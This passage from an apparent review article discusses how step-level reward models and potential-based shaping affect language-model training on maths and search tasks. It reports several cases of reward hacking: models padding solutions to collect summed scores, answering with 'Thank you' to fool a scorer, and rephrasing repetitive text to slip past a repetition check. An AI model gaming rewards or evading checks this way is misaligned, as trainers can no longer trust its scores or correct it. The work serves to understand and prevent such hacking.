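The intermediate scores cancel, as in potential-based shaping, leaving a total of q₁ however long the solution is. To compare the two forms, let s_k be the state after step k and use its score as the potential, so Φ(s_k) = q_k. Answer checking involves no discount here, so γ = 1.

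| | Delta | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for step k | Φ(s_k) − Φ(s_{k+1}) | Φ(s_k) − Φ(s_{k−1}) |
| Total from step k to the end | Φ(s_k) | −Φ(s_{k−1}), if the end has potential 0 |
| Can step k change that total? | Yes | No |

Delta has the opposite sign and compares each step with the next one instead of the previous one. Unlike a reward in an ordinary MDP, its reward for a step therefore depends on text the model writes after that step. This is possible only because the program scores the solution after the model has finished it.

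The more important difference is in the total reward from step k onwards, which the training method uses to adjust that step. With Delta, this total includes the step's own score. Suppose a correct answer is worth 5, and one step scores 0.9 and leads to a correct answer half the time, while another scores 0.2 and does so 60% of the time. Their totals under Delta are 0.9 + 2.5 = 3.4 and 0.2 + 3 = 3.2, so the model learns to prefer the worse step. Potential-based shaping deducts the same amount from both totals, so the model learns to prefer the better step. Delta stops the model from gaining reward by padding its reasoning, but it does not have the 1999 guarantee.

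To show the effect on length, this example compares a 4-step solution with a padded 12-step one, and the scorer gives every step 0.9. In the potential-based row, the bare question and the finished solution are both assumed to have a potential of 0, so the model earns 0.9 on the first step, nothing in between and −0.9 on the last.

| Use of the scores | 4 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Summed | 3.6 | 10.8 |
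| Clip with η = 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Potential-based | 0 | 0 |
| Logarithms, summed | −0.42 | −1.26 |

With summed scores, the padded solution earns more even if its answer is wrong, since 10.8 exceeds 3.6 + 5 = 8.6. The last row uses the logarithm of the probability as the reward for each step, a form given in the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). These logarithms are never positive, so this version favours short solutions instead.

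Gao and colleagues tested the remedies on MATH, a set of competition problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model always output the most likely next word.

| Reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90% |
| Correct answers only | 30.58% |
| With summed step scores (after the first pass through the data) | 11.16% |
| With Clip | 30.30% |
| With Delta | 30.68% |
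| With Clip and Delta together | 31.44% |

Summing the step scores clearly harmed the model, which ended up at less than half its original accuracy. The benefit of the repaired scores is much less certain. The best version beat plain answer checking by less than one percentage point, and it did slightly worse on one of the larger models. The remedies mostly undid damage that the step scores had caused.

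### Taking the worst step instead of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blamed the summing of step rewards. Researchers who use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions commonly rate each solution by its lowest-scoring step, reasoning that one bad step ruins a proof. Cheng and colleagues used the same rule in training. The return from any step up to the worst one is the lowest score in the solution, and the return from any later step is 0.

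In practice, they didn't need to rewrite the training program. They multiplied each score r_i by a weight and summed the results as usual:

r_i\* = r_i × exp(−r_i/T) / Σ exp(−r_j/T)

The weights add up to 1, and the lowest score gets the largest weight. As T approaches zero, only the lowest score counts. T was set to 0.1. In the example above, both solutions come to 0.9, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it.

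Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with summed scores collapsed at step 25, even when the model also received rewards for correct answers. By step 80, the model's average score on five mathematics tests had fallen to around 30, from 39.5 before training. Using the minimum score instead kept training stable for more than 200 steps.

| Reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average on five tests |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5 |
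| Correct answers only | 48.3 |
| Lowest step score only | 49.3 |
| Lowest step score, plus answer checks on a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

The combined method's 5-point lead over answer checking overstates its advantage, because 4.5 of those points come from a single test, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 against 60.0. Cheng and colleagues also reported the best saved version from each run, which tends to favor unstable methods. But the combined method also led answer checking by 3.8 and 2.7 points on two other models, so some of the advantage is probably real.

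Using the minimum step score instead of the sum delayed the exploitation of the scorer but did not end it. At around step 270, the model trained on step scores alone began to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. These replies received high scores because the scorer processes only the text up to the current step and cannot detect that no solution will follow. Summing had rewarded the model for writing more than it needed, but with the minimum, adding steps to a single high-scoring sentence cannot raise the reward.

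### Potentials for search agents

None of these methods uses the form that the 1999 theorem requires. Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, did use it, for language models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. In each turn, the model reasons, sends a query and reads the results, with at most four searches per question. The potential comes from a teacher, which is a frozen copy of the model itself:

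Φ(S) = log of the probability that the teacher gives a correct answer after reading S

Each turn k receives a reward of α[Φ(S_k) − Φ(S_{k−1})], where S_k is the conversation through turn k, Φ is the potential, and α sets the scale. The potential is zero at the end of the conversation.

Suppose the teacher gives the right answer a probability of 1% at the start, 10% after one search and 50% after another, and the model then answers. With α = 0.1, the rewards for the three turns are about 0.23, 0.16 and 0.07. If the second search had instead misled the model and lowered the probability to 2%, the rewards would have been 0.23, −0.16 and 0.39. The rewards total 0.46 in both runs because the total depends only on the starting probability. The model loses 0.16 immediately for the misleading search, but the shaping rewards give neither run an overall advantage.

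Xie and colleagues compared TIPS with PPO, a standard training algorithm, on Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct. The PPO baseline rewarded only correct answers. Averaged over seven tests, TIPS matched a reference answer exactly on 41.71% of questions and PPO on 37.28%. Most of the gain came from questions that require combining several facts, where one would expect shaping to help because a single reward at the end gives the least information about a long chain of searches. On MuSiQue, a test with such questions, the score rose from 8.94% to 17.05%, but on TriviaQA, which has simpler questions, it rose by only 0.6 points. The teacher increased computation by about 12%.

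Under the theorem, any fixed teacher and any α are safe, but some choices worsened results in the same experiments. When Xie and colleagues used a different model as the teacher, the average fell to 29 or 30%, well below training without shaping. A large α reduced a smaller model's score by 3.4%. A version that discarded the negative rewards scored 35.20%, also below PPO. Like the bicycle reward, that version rewarded progress without penalizing setbacks, but it led to worse learning rather than an observed loop.

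Wang et al., in *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization*, also reward each turn of a search by how much it changes the model's own belief in the answer, and they too report higher accuracy than strong existing methods.

### Potentials that stay in the total

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, derived step rewards for mathematics from the shaping formula. Their scorer estimates h_t, the probability that step t contains the first mistake, given that every earlier step was sound. The estimated chance that the solution is still sound after step t is then

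S(t) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_t)

They used log S(t) as the potential, so each step earns log(1 − h_t), which is never positive. If every step has a 90% chance of being sound, this is the case in the last row of the earlier table, where padding reduces the total.

They did not set the final potential to zero, however, so a finished solution keeps log S(T) in its total reward, where T is its last step. They had little choice in their runs without answer checking, because with a final potential of zero every solution would earn the same total and the model would have nothing to learn from. But in those runs the model learns to maximise the scorer's estimate of correctness, and the 1999 theorem cannot guarantee that this agrees with actual correctness.

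The method still worked well. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.5% on six mathematics tests with these rewards alone, 43.7% with answer checking alone and 36.9% with an ordinary process reward model. With the ordinary model, rewards rose while accuracy fell, and the text became almost entirely repetitive. The better scorer and the penalty for extra steps can explain the improvement without policy invariance.

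*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) claims invariance for a similar design, in which the potential is a score for the quality of the model's thinking. The shaping rewards for a response add up to the score of the finished response. This sum is the leftover term that Grześ identified in 2017, and it can change which response is best.

*HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for language-model agents, correctly sets the final potential to zero, which restores the guarantee. But its experiments also set every other potential to zero, so they provide no evidence on whether shaping helps.

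A language model can also supply the potential for other kinds of agents. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), a language model rates an agent's progress from 0 to 1. The paper warns that Text2Reward and Eureka, two systems in which a language model designs the rewards, can use any form of reward, so a bad output can change the best policy. A potential avoids this as long as the program subtracts the same rating it added for a state, but the two ratings may differ if the program queries the language model about that state twice.

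### Loops and errors in the scorer

The failure that most resembles the loops of the 1990s is repeating a correct step to get a second score. The scorer may be right each time, but the scores are added up, so repetition raises the total. Even a perfect judge of correctness would not prevent this, but rewarding the difference between successive scores would. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes the same danger in other tasks, where a bonus at every step can make delaying the end of the task worthwhile. Giving the bonus only once stops it from accumulating, though it can still change which route is best.

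The "Thank you" replies have a different cause. They involve no repetition, and the model was rewarded for them because the scorer was wrong. Cancelling the rewards around a loop would not have helped, because the model had only the scorer's score to maximise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns of a subtler version, in which the scorer rewards steps that merely look plausible and the model learns to sound right while becoming less reliable.

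The theorem protects the best policy from such errors only if a separate check rewards correct answers and the scores serve purely as potentials, set to zero at the end so that the final score drops out of the total.

The answer check can also fail. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The answer checker accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates. The researchers then used a test for repeated text to give such solutions no reward, but the model learned to repeat itself in different words.
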